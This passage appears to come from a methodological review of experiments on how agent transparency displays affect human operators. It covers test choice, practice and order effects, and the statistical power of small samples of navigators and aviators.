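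The choice of test can also affect the conclusion. In the second self-selection experiment, the overall test of sensitivity fell just short of significance, so the researchers didn't run the planned comparison between low and high transparency. But when they calculated the difference between the two for their pooled analysis, its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. A reader could count the same data as a failure to find the effect or as modest support for it. Stating the main comparison before collecting data would avoid this ambiguity.

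### Novices, experts and practice

The students in the self-selection experiments were still improving when they finished. Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge that experts might use transparency differently, and that the task is simpler than real vehicle control, with less multitasking.

Practice is a particular problem when each person uses several displays. Researchers vary the order so that no display always comes last, but this doesn't help if learning from one display changes how people use the next. Tatasciore and colleagues could not rule out that letting participants choose their display in one block had affected how they used the fixed displays in the others. The second experiment had 88 people and six orders, so only about 15 people followed each one. For questions about learning, testing each display on a separate group is safer, though it requires more people. Researchers could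 also train everyone until their scores stop improving before introducing the graph.

Some studies do recruit people with relevant experience. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues) tested 34 nautical navigators with a system for avoiding collisions and groundings. When each person uses both displays, a sample of 34 gives 95% power only for effects of about d = 0.64 or larger. With the 24 army aviators in Vogl's study, the effect would have to be about d = 0.77 or larger. If experts benefit only as much as students do, experiments of this size will often fail to detect the benefit.

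Researchers could use students to find out which manipulation has a large effect, then test only that comparison with experts. This would require fewer experts, who are scarce, but it could miss a mechanism that depends on experience, such as a pilot's knowledge of where an autopilot tends to fail. Researchers could look for such mechanisms in individual experts by running a few long sessions with many wrong recommendations in each, even when the group is too small to estimate an average effect.
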